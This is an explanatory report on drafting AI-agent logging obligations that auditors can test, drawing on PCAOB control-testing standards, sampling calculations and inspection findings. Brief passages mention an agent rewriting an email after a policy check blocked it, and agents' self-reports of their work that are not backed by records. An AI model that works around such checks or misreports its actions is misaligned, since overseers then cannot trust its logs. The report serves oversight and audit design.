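# Record-keeping obligations for AI agents: writing them so that auditors can test them

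## AI agents, their logs and what an audit of them needs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as databases, email or code, with limited human direction. An agent can mistakenly delete a file, pay an invoice or send a document to a stranger, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are usually limited to the text it produces. Someone may later have to establish how an agent's mistake happened, so lawmakers have started to require records. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems, meaning those in a list of sensitive uses or regulated products, to be capable of logging events automatically. Such records are of little use unless an auditor who was not present at the events can check them.

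### One run, step by step

An agent has two main parts: a language model and the ordinary program code around it, which engineers call the harness. The model reads and produces text, and it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The harness sends the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool and passes the result back, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. A tool call is one such request to an outside program, together with its inputs and result.

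*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an imaginary firm whose document agent is allowed to read a case folder, summarize it and email documents. Suppose an employee asks this agent to send a translated summary to an outside lawyer and, in an addition to Zhao's case, another company runs the agent that translates it. The harness can record every step of the run. The last column of the table lists the other systems that could also record each step.

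| Step | What happens | Who else could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The employee types the request | The firm's login system, though it shows only who signed in |
| Model call | The harness sends the request to the model, which asks to read the folder | The model provider |
| Tool call | The harness fetches the folder and returns its text to the model | The firm's document store |
| Handover | The agent passes the summary to the translation agent | The translation company |
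| Approval | The employee agrees to the sending of this file to this address | The firm's authorization server (a separate system that issues permissions), if the approval passes through it |
| Outside effect | The email leaves the firm | The firm's mail gateway and the recipient's mail server |

The entries in that column could be collected, but an agent framework, the software kit developers use to build an agent, does not normally collect them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had a language model read the source code of sixteen frameworks, quoting file and line for every verdict, and found that in all sixteen only the harness wrote the record. A model from a second vendor repeated the exercise and also found no exception. So a firm that wants the gateway's or the translation company's records has to obtain them itself.

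A task is hardest to trace at the handover, because the two companies keep separate files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorization token (the digital proof of permission), the time and the outcome for every exchange between agents, along with an identifier for the whole workflow. Without a shared identifier, an investigator with both files can only guess which request led to which translation.

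### Some terms

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organization's computing assets. Each entry in the log describes one event, defined as an observable occurrence. The word "observable" matters because, if no system watches for an event, the log looks the same whether or not the event happened.

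A control is a manual or automated procedure meant to prevent or detect a specified failure. For example, a mail gateway might refuse any attachment without a recorded approval. Controls like this depend on IT general controls, which govern access, program changes and operations, and on which the reliability of everything a system produces depends. IT general controls cover who can delete log entries, who can change the harness's code, and whether anyone reviews those changes. If one engineer can edit the log store without anyone noticing, an auditor can trust its entries only as much as they trust that engineer.

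In an audit, an independent person uses evidence to compare what happened with a stated requirement, and reports the result. As Zhao explains, professional standards require the auditor to ask, before starting work, whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. If either condition is not met, the audit can fail before the auditor examines any logs.

A log is complete if it contains every event that should be in it. It is accurate if each recorded event happened as recorded. A log can have either property without the other. If the firm's agent sends four emails and logs three of them faithfully, the log is accurate but incomplete. To test accuracy, an auditor picks an entry and looks for the event behind it. That method cannot find missing entries, so to test completeness the auditor has to start with a source outside the log, such as the gateway's list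 of delivered mail, and check that each item has an entry.

### Four kinds of record

When a company reports that its agent "has logs", it usually means debugging logs, which engineers keep to find faults and slow components. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, publishes draft conventions for AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that monitoring software leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default. Recording the inputs and results of tool calls is also optional. A firm that kept to the defaults could know that its agent ran an email tool at 10:02 and how long the call took, but not who received the email. The default is reasonable because the content is bulky and often contains personal data. By contrast, OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation describes a feature, on by default for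 new sessions, that shows each step's recorded inputs and outputs. The contents of a debugging log therefore depend a good deal on which product the firm bought.

A record for accountability has to connect an action to a rule and to a person. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the auditor's task to finding out what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper also proves that if deciding whether someone followed a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the question cannot be decided from the log, however many events it holds. A log can lose context just as easily. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log that holds only the final sending cannot distinguish this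 from a routine email, and an investigator would want to know whether the rewrite was a correction or a way around the block.

A log also contains the agent's own account of its work, typically a closing message such as "I sent the summary to the lawyer, as you approved." The message may well be true, but the model generated it in the same way as any other text, so it doesn't prove that the agent sent the summary or that the user approved it. The harness stores such statements in the same file as genuine tool results, and readers mix them up. Dai and colleagues gave run records to three AI models, asked them questions about the runs, and had them label the passages they relied on. The models labelled too many passages as corroborated, meaning that the passages rested on something other than the agent's own words. They exceeded the correct share by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

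Whether an outsider can rely on a record as evidence depends on who wrote it. Dai and colleagues use the courtroom term "hearsay" for a record backed only by its own writer. Their most telling case involved no tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved a record containing neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason, or because of an input the harness did not accept, left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Every entry in those records was true, but no reader could have noticed the gaps.

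The researchers noticed because their test environment kept a second ledger, outside the harness, of exchanges between the harness and the model. In one set of runs, with the rules of comparison fixed in advance, checking the ledger against the record exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no alarm on 84 untouched records. The result is strong, but it comes from a sandbox the researchers controlled. A company has to find a second source of records among the systems it already runs, or build one, and each source will cover only part of the agent's activity. A mail gateway, for example, does not record file deletions. A digital signature on the harness's own log does not fill the gap. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the content and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show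 whether the content is true or includes everything relevant.

### From obligation to finding

A record-keeping rule creates an obligation. The company sets up a control to meet it, and the control leaves evidence as it operates. An auditor tests that evidence and reaches one of three findings: the company met the obligation, it did not, or the evidence is insufficient to tell.

Suppose an obligation says only "keep appropriate logs." As its control, the firm switches on its framework's default logging. An auditor testing this can confirm that the log files exist. If she objects that the email entries lack recipients, the firm can reply that it did not consider recipients appropriate to log, and the obligation gives her no basis for disagreeing. It doesn't specify which events and fields to log, for what period, or who or what must write the logs, so only having no files at all would count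 as a breach. The fault is in the obligation, although it becomes apparent only when someone tries to write the test.

Vague wording in a law is defensible only if a technical standard, a contract or the company's own policy sets the details before the audit. Lawmakers have good reason to be vague, because they write for thousands of different systems and cannot list the fields for each, and because general terms go out of date more slowly than technical ones. Scarfone and Souppaya deliberately avoid detailed recommendations because logging needs vary so much between organizations. But if nobody sets the details, the company and the auditor end up negotiating the rule after the events it was supposed to govern.

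Zhao takes the imaginary firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" and narrows it to a claim about the emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The claim is that each email fell within a permission that named the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person had approved the permission beforehand. A hash is a file's fingerprint, which changes if the file does. The relevant records are the agent's log, the authorization server's list of permissions and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

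With that in place, an auditor can test each email and reach a verdict. For one email, all three records agree, and it complied. For another, the chat interface shows that the employee clicked to confirm, but the authorization server's list contains no permission. If that list is complete, this one email refutes the claim for the whole of March. For a third email, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour during a storage migration. Since a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed, the right verdict is "undecidable", with a separate finding about the lost log.

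Zhao constructed these records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show how often each outcome occurs. Making the claim precise also excluded emails without attachments, so a confidential paragraph pasted into the body of one would go unexamined. Whoever writes the precise version has to know which events matter. No version covers what the employee understood when approving.

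### What differs from ordinary software

Auditors have long applied this chain to payroll and accounting systems, but it is harder to apply to agents for several reasons. An auditor who doubts a payroll figure can run the same inputs through the same version of the program and expect the same result. An agent given the same request twice may take a different path the second time, as Kainan and Hershman note. A rerun therefore can't replace a record of the original run, and auditors depend more on the log than they would with an ordinary system.

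The model behind an agent can also change. A firm may request a model by its general name and receive an answer from a particular dated version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, as does Kainan and Hershman's proposed log, but neither makes the second field mandatory. If a firm leaves it blank, an investigator may be unable to tell which version produced a disputed action.

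Responsibility for an action can also be spread across several systems. In a conventional application, a logged change can be traced to a session and the session to a user, all within one organization. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this breaks down when an agent delegates to other agents, since every system along the way receives a valid credential but nobody preserves the link from the final action back to the person who asked for it. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

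Finally, AI agents can produce too many records for anyone to read in full. One workflow can involve dozens of tool calls, several agents and searches over thousands of documents, and a large firm may run many such workflows at once. Auditors will have to draw samples, and a sample cannot include events missing from the log. What must a record-keeping rule specify so that an independent person can establish whether a company met it?

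## How auditors test IT general controls

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the managers of a US public company must report each year on whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. Internal control here means the procedures that provide reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also give an opinion, following *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The standard was written for accounts, but much of its method also applies to AI agents' logs, because both are records that software keeps of events the auditor did not see.

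Fewer companies may need this audit in future. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to require the auditor's opinion only from "large accelerated filers", its name for the biggest listed companies. The proposal would also raise the threshold for that group from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* cites the SEC's estimate that the proposal would exempt about 60% of the companies now subject to the requirement. The SEC had still not decided on the proposal in September, according to Umesh's *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026).

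### Why the accounts depend on general controls

A company's expense figure might come from a program that matches each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and blocks payment when they disagree. An auditor can test the program on a few invoices and find that it works, but whether it worked for the rest of the year depends on things outside the program. She checks access, because the match is unreliable if someone can edit invoice amounts directly in the database. She checks program changes, because if a programmer can loosen the matching rule without approval, a test in March doesn't show that the program worked in June. She also checks operations, because the nightly job that loads delivery records could fail without anyone noticing.

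The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide to judging failures in these controls, *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008), calls this dependence a reliance chain. A general control supports an objective, such as "only approved changes reach the live system". The objective supports an automated control or a report, which keeps errors out of the accounts. A weak general control therefore removes the grounds for trusting the programs that depend on it, but does not by itself make any figure wrong. One weakness can affect several accounts at once.

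An agent's log depends on a similar chain. Even if its entries are accurate on the day of the test, that doesn't make the log reliable evidence in an earlier dispute if an engineer could have switched off the logging code in between.

### Walkthrough and design

An imaginary company makes 6,000 changes a year to its accounting programs, most of them small. A finance manager must approve each change before anyone installs it in the live system. The auditor judges this control against a specific target, called the control objective, which here is that only approved changes go live.

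The auditor usually starts with a walkthrough. In a walkthrough of an accounting process, she follows one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. For IT controls, she follows one change to a system, such as a March change to how it calculates discounts. She reads the request, finds the approval and the test results, and looks up the installation date in the live system. She also asks the people involved what the procedure requires and what happens in cases unlike this one. A developer might explain that when the system fails at night, he installs a fix first and asks for approval in the morning, which she could not have learned from the paperwork for the March change.

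With this knowledge she can judge design effectiveness, which is whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. At this company it would not, because even if the manager approved every request carefully, developers could still install unapproved code with their accounts. The company could fix the design by removing developers' installation rights or by configuring the installation software to block any change without an approval number.

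Operating effectiveness means that the control worked as designed and that the person performing it had the authority and competence to do so. An auditor who confuses this with design effectiveness can waste a lot of effort. If an agent's log has no field for an email's recipient, she could sample a thousand entries, find that each one follows the format, and still have no record of who received the emails. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, adds a third stage, implementation. Its *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) has auditors check whether the agency put the control in place, as well as assess its design and operation.

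### Four ways to test whether a control worked

The PCAOB standard ranks four procedures by the evidence they ordinarily produce. The weakest is inquiry, or asking people, which is never sufficient on its own to conclude that a control is effective. The finance manager may truthfully say that he approves every change he knows of, but he may not know about the fixes made at night.

Observation gives somewhat stronger evidence than inquiry. The auditor watches the manager handle the day's requests one morning and learns that he can do it. Because he knew he was being watched, she can't conclude that he handles requests the same way on other days.

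Using inspection, the auditor can check past changes by taking some from throughout the year and comparing when each was approved with when it was installed. However, the manager has about 24 requests to deal with every working day, and the records would look perfect even if he approved them in batches without opening them. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns, specifically about reviews by managers, that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that the review was effective.

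In re-performance, the strongest procedure, the auditor carries out the control herself. She reads the request, compares it with the installed code, and checks whether she would have made the same decision with the same information. If the change did something the request didn't mention, the control failed, even if the manager approved the change promptly.

The wording of a rule partly determines which testing methods an auditor can use. If an approval leaves a record of the approver's name, the time and the exact version of the code, an auditor can inspect and re-perform it years later. If the rule requires only "human approval", the approval may leave no record, and the auditor can only ask the people involved about it.

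Under the standard, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts cannot infer that the controls over them worked. She has to test the controls directly, since the accounts may be right only because nobody happened to make a mistake that year. Similarly, a company cannot show that its agent's log is complete by pointing out that no investigator has complained about it.

### How many items to test

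An auditor needs more evidence when a control is more likely to fail and when its failure would do more harm. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor considers, among other things, past errors, changes in staff or transaction volume, how much judgment the control requires, and how far it relies on other controls. An automated control generally carries less risk than a manual one if the general controls around it work. Auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control failed than to conclude that it worked. The standard does not specify sample sizes.

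To decide how many items to test, auditors use statistics and manuals such as the *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which GAO and a council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE) publish for audits of federal agencies. Before drawing a sample, the auditor writes down the population, the period and what counts as a deviation. One of the manual's examples is "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual." At the imaginary company, a deviation could be a change that went live before a finance manager approved it, or without any approval.

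Suppose 5% of the company's changes are deviations. A change drawn at random is then clean with probability 0.95, and two in a row are clean with probability 0.95 × 0.95. For n changes the probability is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The auditor wants a sample so large that a completely clean result would be unlikely if the true rate were 5% or worse. If she accepts a 10% chance of being misled, which is what 90% confidence means here, she needs the smallest n that brings the product down to 0.10. Taking logarithms gives

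$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - \text{confidence})}{\ln(1 - \text{tolerable rate})}$$

rounded up to a whole number. The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate she is willing to accept. For 90% confidence and a 5% tolerable rate, the sum is −2.303 divided by −0.0513, or 44.9, so she tests 45 changes and every one of them has to be clean.

| Confidence | Tolerable rate | Formula | GAO/CIGIE table |
|---|---|---|---|
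| 80% | 5% | 31.4, so 32 | 32 |
| 90% | 5% | 44.9, so 45 | 45 |
| 95% | 5% | 58.4, so 59 | 58 |

The manual's sample of 58, if all items are clean, gives 94.9% confidence, just short of 95%, but the difference hardly matters. Its figures are based on random selection from more than 5,000 items. A smaller population reduces the required sample only slightly. For a company with 400 changes a year, the sample of 45 would drop to 43.

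Testing 25 changes and finding no exceptions is weaker evidence than most readers of an audit report would suppose. The same formula shows why. If the true deviation rate were 1 − 0.10^(1/25), or 8.8%, a random sample of 25 changes would still be clean 10% of the time. So at 90% confidence the auditor cannot rule out a rate of up to about 9%, which at this company means more than 500 unapproved changes in the year.

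An auditor who expects an occasional lapse can plan a larger sample, but she has to choose its size in advance. At 90% confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, the GAO/CIGIE table allows one deviation in 78 items, two in 105 and three in 132. If she finds one deviation in 45 items and then tests another 33, under the manual she should not evaluate the extra items with the same tables. Counting the result as one in 78 would raise her chance of passing a control with a true deviation rate of 5% from 10% to 14%. The first 45 items contain no deviations 9.9% of the time, and another 4.3% of the time they contain exactly one and the next 33 contain none. The Institute of Internal Auditors is more lenient and suggests that, depending on the size of the population, an additional clean sample may justify treating an exception as isolated. That seems defensible only if she planned the second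 sample beforehand and calculated the risk for both stages together.

Under the GAO/CIGIE manual, an auditor counts a sampled change as a deviation if the company cannot find the approval and no other procedure settles the matter. Otherwise, a company would be better off losing a record than keeping one that shows a failure. In Zhao's teaching case, an email whose permission record had vanished was "undecidable". Both judgments can be right because they concern different questions. Nobody can tell whether a person approved that particular email, but a company that must be able to show approval and can't has not met that requirement.

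If a law requires a log entry for every tool call, the tolerable rate of missing entries is zero, and auditors can confirm that only by checking every call. Even to be 95% confident that fewer than one call in a thousand went unlogged, an auditor would have to sample 2,995 calls and find every one logged. Computers have made checking every item easier. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), auditors sometimes analyze every transaction in an account instead of a sample. A rule could therefore require auditors to check every item where software can do the checking, and leave sampling for the checks that need a person's judgment.

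### Which list to sample from

An imaginary company has two lists of changes: the requests in its ticketing system and the live system's own record of installations. An auditor who samples from the requests can check whether the manager approved the changes people asked for, but she will miss any fix that a developer installed without a request. To find those fixes, she has to sample from the installations and look for an approval for each one.

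Accountants distinguish these directions of testing by what each can detect. To test whether recorded expenses are real, an auditor following the GAO/CIGIE manual picks amounts from the ledger and examines the invoices behind them. Starting from the invoices would miss fictitious expenses, which have no invoices. To test whether recorded revenue is complete, the auditor picks shipments from a shipping log and traces them into the ledger, because starting from the ledger would miss sales that nobody recorded. The manual warns against sampling from file drawers unless the auditor has determined that the drawers hold everything.

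The same holds for an agent's log. A sample of entries can show whether those entries are accurate, but not whether any are missing. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails and logs 9,500 of them accurately. An auditor could check all 9,500 entries and find nothing wrong. But if she draws 59 emails at random from the mail gateway's delivery list and looks for each one in the log, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing.

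A reconciliation goes further than a sample because the company or the auditor compares the entire log with the gateway's full record and explains every difference. Some differences will be innocent, such as when the gateway delivered a message twice after a timeout or an employee sent an email by hand from the agent's account. Sorting these out requires an identifier that appears in both records. If the gateway doesn't mark which messages came from the agent, the auditor cannot define the population. A rule meant to secure completeness therefore has to require the shared identifier and either name an outside record to compare with the log or make the company name one.

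The outside list can be defective as well. The GAO/CIGIE manual asks only for a source "likely to contain all the items", which is a matter of judgment. Often the company being audited supplies the list, perhaps as a spreadsheet that an employee exported from the gateway. The amendments in the SEC notice, which apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, specify how auditors should evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to them. The PCAOB alert concerns reports from the company's own systems, and describes auditors who relied on a report without ever testing the query that produced it. A date filter that stops at 11 p.m. would drop the night's emails from the export without any sign. The auditor can watch the employee run the query, or get the list directly from the gateway's operator. She should do one of these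 if the same engineers run both the agent and the gateway.

### Carrying the result to year-end

An opinion on internal control refers to one date, normally the last day of the company's financial year. Auditors cannot do all their testing on that day, so they test some controls earlier and then extend the result to the year-end, which they call rolling it forward. Tests give more evidence when they cover a longer period and when they are done closer to the date, so auditors have to balance the two.

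Suppose an auditor sampled changes from January to September and found no problems. How much more evidence she needs for the last quarter depends on the control's risk, the quality of the earlier evidence, the length of the remaining period, and whether anything significant has changed. Under the PCAOB alert, inquiry can be enough if the risk is low, the earlier test was nearly complete and found no exceptions, the remaining period is short, and the controls are the same. If the company replaced its approval software in November, the September result is very little evidence about December, and she needs to test the new software.

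Because the PCAOB standard focuses on a single date, a company that repairs a broken control before year-end can receive a clean opinion, provided that the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it. The auditor need not test the old control for that opinion, but if she also wants to rely on the control in auditing the accounts, she needs evidence for the whole period of reliance. This approach suits investors, who mostly want to know whether the company's controls are sound now, but it would work poorly for logs. An investigator may need to know what an agent did on April 9, and a log that began to work in August won't show it. A logging rule should therefore require the control to operate throughout a stated period, and the auditor should sample from the whole period.

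### From deviations to a conclusion

A control can fail occasionally and still be effective, because internal control offers reasonable assurance, not certainty. When the auditor finds a deviation, she investigates its cause before deciding what it means. Suppose she tests 78 changes and finds that three went live without approval. The table allows one deviation in 78, so she concludes that the control did not operate effectively. Because all three were repairs made at night, she can also identify where the control failed.

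Next she judges how severe the deficiency is, based on how likely the company's controls are to miss an error in the accounts and how large that error could be. The error need not have occurred. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss an error large enough to be material, the deficiency is a material weakness, and a single material weakness obliges her to give an adverse opinion. A less severe deficiency that still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting is a significant deficiency, which she must report in writing to the audit committee.

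General controls make this harder because they affect the accounts only through other controls. The Institute of Internal Auditors has the assessor trace the chain from the general control to the accounts. There must be a reasonable possibility that the failure defeats the general control's objective, that an automated control or report then stops working properly, and that a material error goes undetected as a result. The assessor also considers failures at different points together. If two unrelated controls each have a 10% chance of letting through a $1 million error, the chance that both do so is only 1%. If the failures share a cause, such as one careless administrator, a combined error of $2 million may be much more likely.

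Other controls can make up for the one that failed. In one of the guide's examples, a company protects its ledger program by having the corporate controller approve every request, a change board review every change, and the accounting department test every change. Even if the controller's approval is frequently missing, the other two controls may be enough, so long as someone has shown that they work. The imaginary company's auditor would want to know whether the night repairs also skipped the board review and the testing. If they did, those controls can't make up for the missing approval. Under the guide, anyone who wants to call the failure minor must prove that it is.

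All of this requires a measure of harm. In accounting, the measure is an error in the accounts large enough to be material. A logging obligation has no equivalent unless its drafters define one. Ten missing entries for folder reads may be trivial, while one missing entry for a payment may defeat the purpose of the log. If the rule does not specify which gaps are serious, each auditor will have to invent a scale.

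If the company restricts what the auditor may examine and she cannot finish the work, she must either withdraw or disclaim an opinion, which means stating that she does not give one. Neither is a finding that the controls failed. A company that refuses access to its gateway records should not expect a good report on its log, but the auditor has not shown that the log is bad.

### When a control stays the same from year to year

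Testing everything again each year would be expensive, and the PCAOB standard allows a shortcut called benchmarking for some automated controls. Suppose the imaginary company does make its installation software refuse changes without an approval number. The auditor tests this control in the first year and establishes a baseline. In the second year she may rely on the earlier test if she verifies that the control has not changed, and if the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations remain effective and she continues to test them. A report showing when the company last compiled the program can serve as evidence that the control has not changed. The shortcut is reasonable because fatigue and absence do not affect a fully automated control. She has to establish a new baseline after a time that depends on the circumstances.

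"Unchanged" covers more than the code. A program that calculates interest may depend on a table of rates, so the table must also remain sound. The standard also describes a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts. That control stops being effective once the file contains negative amounts, even though nobody has changed its code.

The PCAOB adopted this standard in 2007, and it does not address how to handle a system whose model, prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or tool list may change every week. Its reasoning still partly applies. The part of a harness that writes a log entry for each tool call is ordinary code, and a good candidate for benchmarking. But a new model can break it, just as negative amounts broke the accounting control. SWE-agent, for example, left gaps in its record when a model sent several tool calls in one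 reply. If a company had tested such a harness with a model that never did this, it would have had a clean baseline. Its log would then have been incomplete from the day it switched to a model that did, even though the logging code had not changed.

A new tool can do similar damage if it reaches the outside world by a route that the harness does not record. Editing the prompt probably doesn't affect the log if the harness records every call regardless of what the model writes. But if the prompt includes an instruction to note the reason for each email before sending it, the prompt is part of the control, much as the rate table is part of the interest calculation, and editing it changes the control.

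Some controls shouldn't be benchmarked. If a model selects which emails need a person's approval, it may treat two identical requests differently, so one successful test establishes very little even when every component stays the same. An auditor would do better to sample the model's decisions over the whole period, as she would for a control that a person performs.

Under the PCAOB standard, benchmarking is especially suitable for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers alter the program, because changes are then unlikely. This reasoning doesn't hold for hosted models, because the vendor can replace the model behind a general name at any time, even though the customer can't alter it. To check whether the model has changed, the auditor would need the dated model version from each response, or evidence from the vendor. An outside service's own auditor can report on the service's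 controls, but the report gives evidence of operating effectiveness only if it includes tests of operation. If the report covers a period that ended well before the date in question, the company's auditor has to find out what has changed since.

A logging rule could list the parts that make up the baseline: the harness code, the model version, the prompt, the tool list and the logging settings. The company would record the version of each part and the date of every change, and repeat a fixed set of test runs after any change that could affect the log. The runs should include a reply with several tool calls, a call that the harness rejects, and a call to every new tool, and the log should be compared against an outside record. Daily retesting by hand would be too much to ask of teams that edit their prompts every day, but software can run the tests automatically. Without retesting, auditors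 would be relying on a test of an agent that the company no longer uses.

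## What inspections of company audits keep finding

Auditors do not always carry out the tests their standard requires, so the PCAOB inspects their work and publishes the results. Companies separately disclose material weaknesses they find in their own internal control. Either kind of finding can occur without the other. If developers at the imaginary company installed unapproved code all year and the auditor caught them, the company had a weakness but the audit was sound. The audit would be deficient if the auditor never checked for approvals, even if the company had approved every change. Both kinds of finding are relevant to anyone drafting a logging rule, because companies will keep the logs and auditors will test them.

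### How PCAOB inspects an audit

Every year, PCAOB inspects each firm that audits more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the people who did the work. At the firms it inspects every year, PCAOB chooses most audits because they seem risky, for example because the accounting is complex, and picks some at random so that its choices are harder to predict. The audit firm has no say in the selection.

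If inspectors still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they send the firm a "comment form". Part I.A of the firm's inspection report lists the most serious deficiencies, where, in the PCAOB's view, the firm signed its opinion on the accounts or on internal control without sufficient appropriate evidence. Part I.B lists lesser breaches, such as failing to tell the audit committee something it should have heard, and Part I.C lists breaches of the independence rules.

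Across all inspected firms, 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those reviewed in 2024 had a Part I.A deficiency. The "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, had lower rates of 26% and 20%. Among small firms outside the global networks, the rate was about 61% in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the Big Four's rate fell to 8% in 2025.

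In 2023, 39% of randomly selected audits had Part I.A deficiencies, compared with 40% of those selected for risk. In 2024 the random rate fell to 19%, while the risk-based rate was 37%. Both are below the all-firm rate, probably because they exclude the small firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years. Even in the random group, 76% of audits had at least one deficiency of some kind.

The Big Four's figures show a similar contrast. The table gives totals from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and its companion reports, *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026). The last row combines audits selected at random with a few selected by a team that studies emerging topics.

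| Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All audits reviewed | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| Chosen for risk | 47 of 171 (27%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| Chosen at random or by topic | 12 of 59 (20%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The PCAOB warns that the audits it selects are not a representative sample of a firm's audits, so investors can't use the overall rates to judge how likely a typical audit is to be deficient. An authority that inspected agents' logs only after complaints would have the same problem. To describe logs in general, it would need a separate random sample with its own published rate.

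### Reports that nobody tested

Auditors often rely on lists and reports from the company's software without checking that they are complete and accurate. About 17% of comment forms included this fault in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, according to PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024). The fault has become rarer at some large firms. At EY, inspectors found nine audits in 2023, ten in 2024 and one in 2025 in which the auditors had not tested data or reports used in the company's controls. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the next largest firms, untested data and reports were still among the most common deficiencies in 2025, although auditors there had used them to test the accounts themselves.

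One of KPMG's clients obtained customer usage data from another company, adjusted it, uploaded it to its own system and later extracted some of it to calculate costs. The PCAOB found that KPMG had tested no control over the adjustments. KPMG had tested the automated controls over the upload and the extraction, but without examining how they were programmed or otherwise getting enough evidence that they worked. An agent's log can pass through similar steps. Entries can go missing when the harness writes them, when another program sends them to a central store, or when an employee exports a file for the auditor.

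A rule that says "the company shall make its logs available to the auditor" invites this fault because it treats the exported file as the log itself. The drafters could require the company to supply the query and filters used to produce the file, and the number of entries written, stored and exported. An auditor who sees that 10,000 entries were written and 9,400 exported can ask what happened to the other 600. These counts would supplement a comparison with an outside record.

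The PCAOB describes a related fault in the audit of a company that used an outside service to process its revenue. The service's own auditor had listed controls that customers needed to operate, but the company's auditor tested none of them. Similarly, a vendor that hosts agents' logs might store every entry it receives but rely on the customer to switch on logging for each new agent. If a rule allows the vendor's audit report to serve as proof of compliance, nobody has to check whether the customer switched logging on.

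### Tests on the wrong dates

PCAOB staff often see audits in which the team tested a control partway through the year and then did nothing, not even ask questions, to cover the months up to year-end. KPMG did the opposite in its audit of another client, which held assets for its customers and needed passwords stored on mobile devices to reach them. KPMG tested the control over transactions by examining some that took place after year-end, but didn't check whether the control had changed since year-end, or whether the client had the devices and passwords at year-end.

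A rule that says "The company shall test its logging once a year" would invite the first fault, because a month after the test the company could stop logging one of its tools and still comply. A rule that lets a company answer an investigator by showing that its logging works today could lead to the second. The rule could require both a dated list of changes and an automatic daily comparison of the log with an outside record. An auditor could then see which days had no comparison or an unexplained difference.

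### Reviews whose content nobody examined

At a third client, a control required staff to test and approve every change to an IT system before it went live. KPMG chose this control for testing but did not evaluate what the reviewer did to establish that the changes had been properly tested and approved. KPMG also tested an automated control over purchases that used data from the same system. The PCAOB judged that test insufficient too, because it depended on the control over changes.

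In another case, an internal team at a lender rechecked the risk ratings on a sample of its commercial loans each year. The audit committee had approved a plan listing the lending units the team would cover. The team had not finished all of them, so its reviews, however good they were, covered less than planned. KPMG's testing failed to take this into account.

Suppose a logging rule reads "a qualified person shall regularly review the logs." Someone who scrolls through the file each Friday complies, and an auditor has no basis for judging whether the review was adequate. The rule could instead require the company to record which entries the review must cover, which events the reviewer must look for (such as an email to a new recipient) and what the reviewer decided about each one. The auditor could then repeat part of the review. A fixed list may lead reviewers to overlook other events,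 so the company would have to update it when an incident reveals one that is missing.

### Controls that miss the risk

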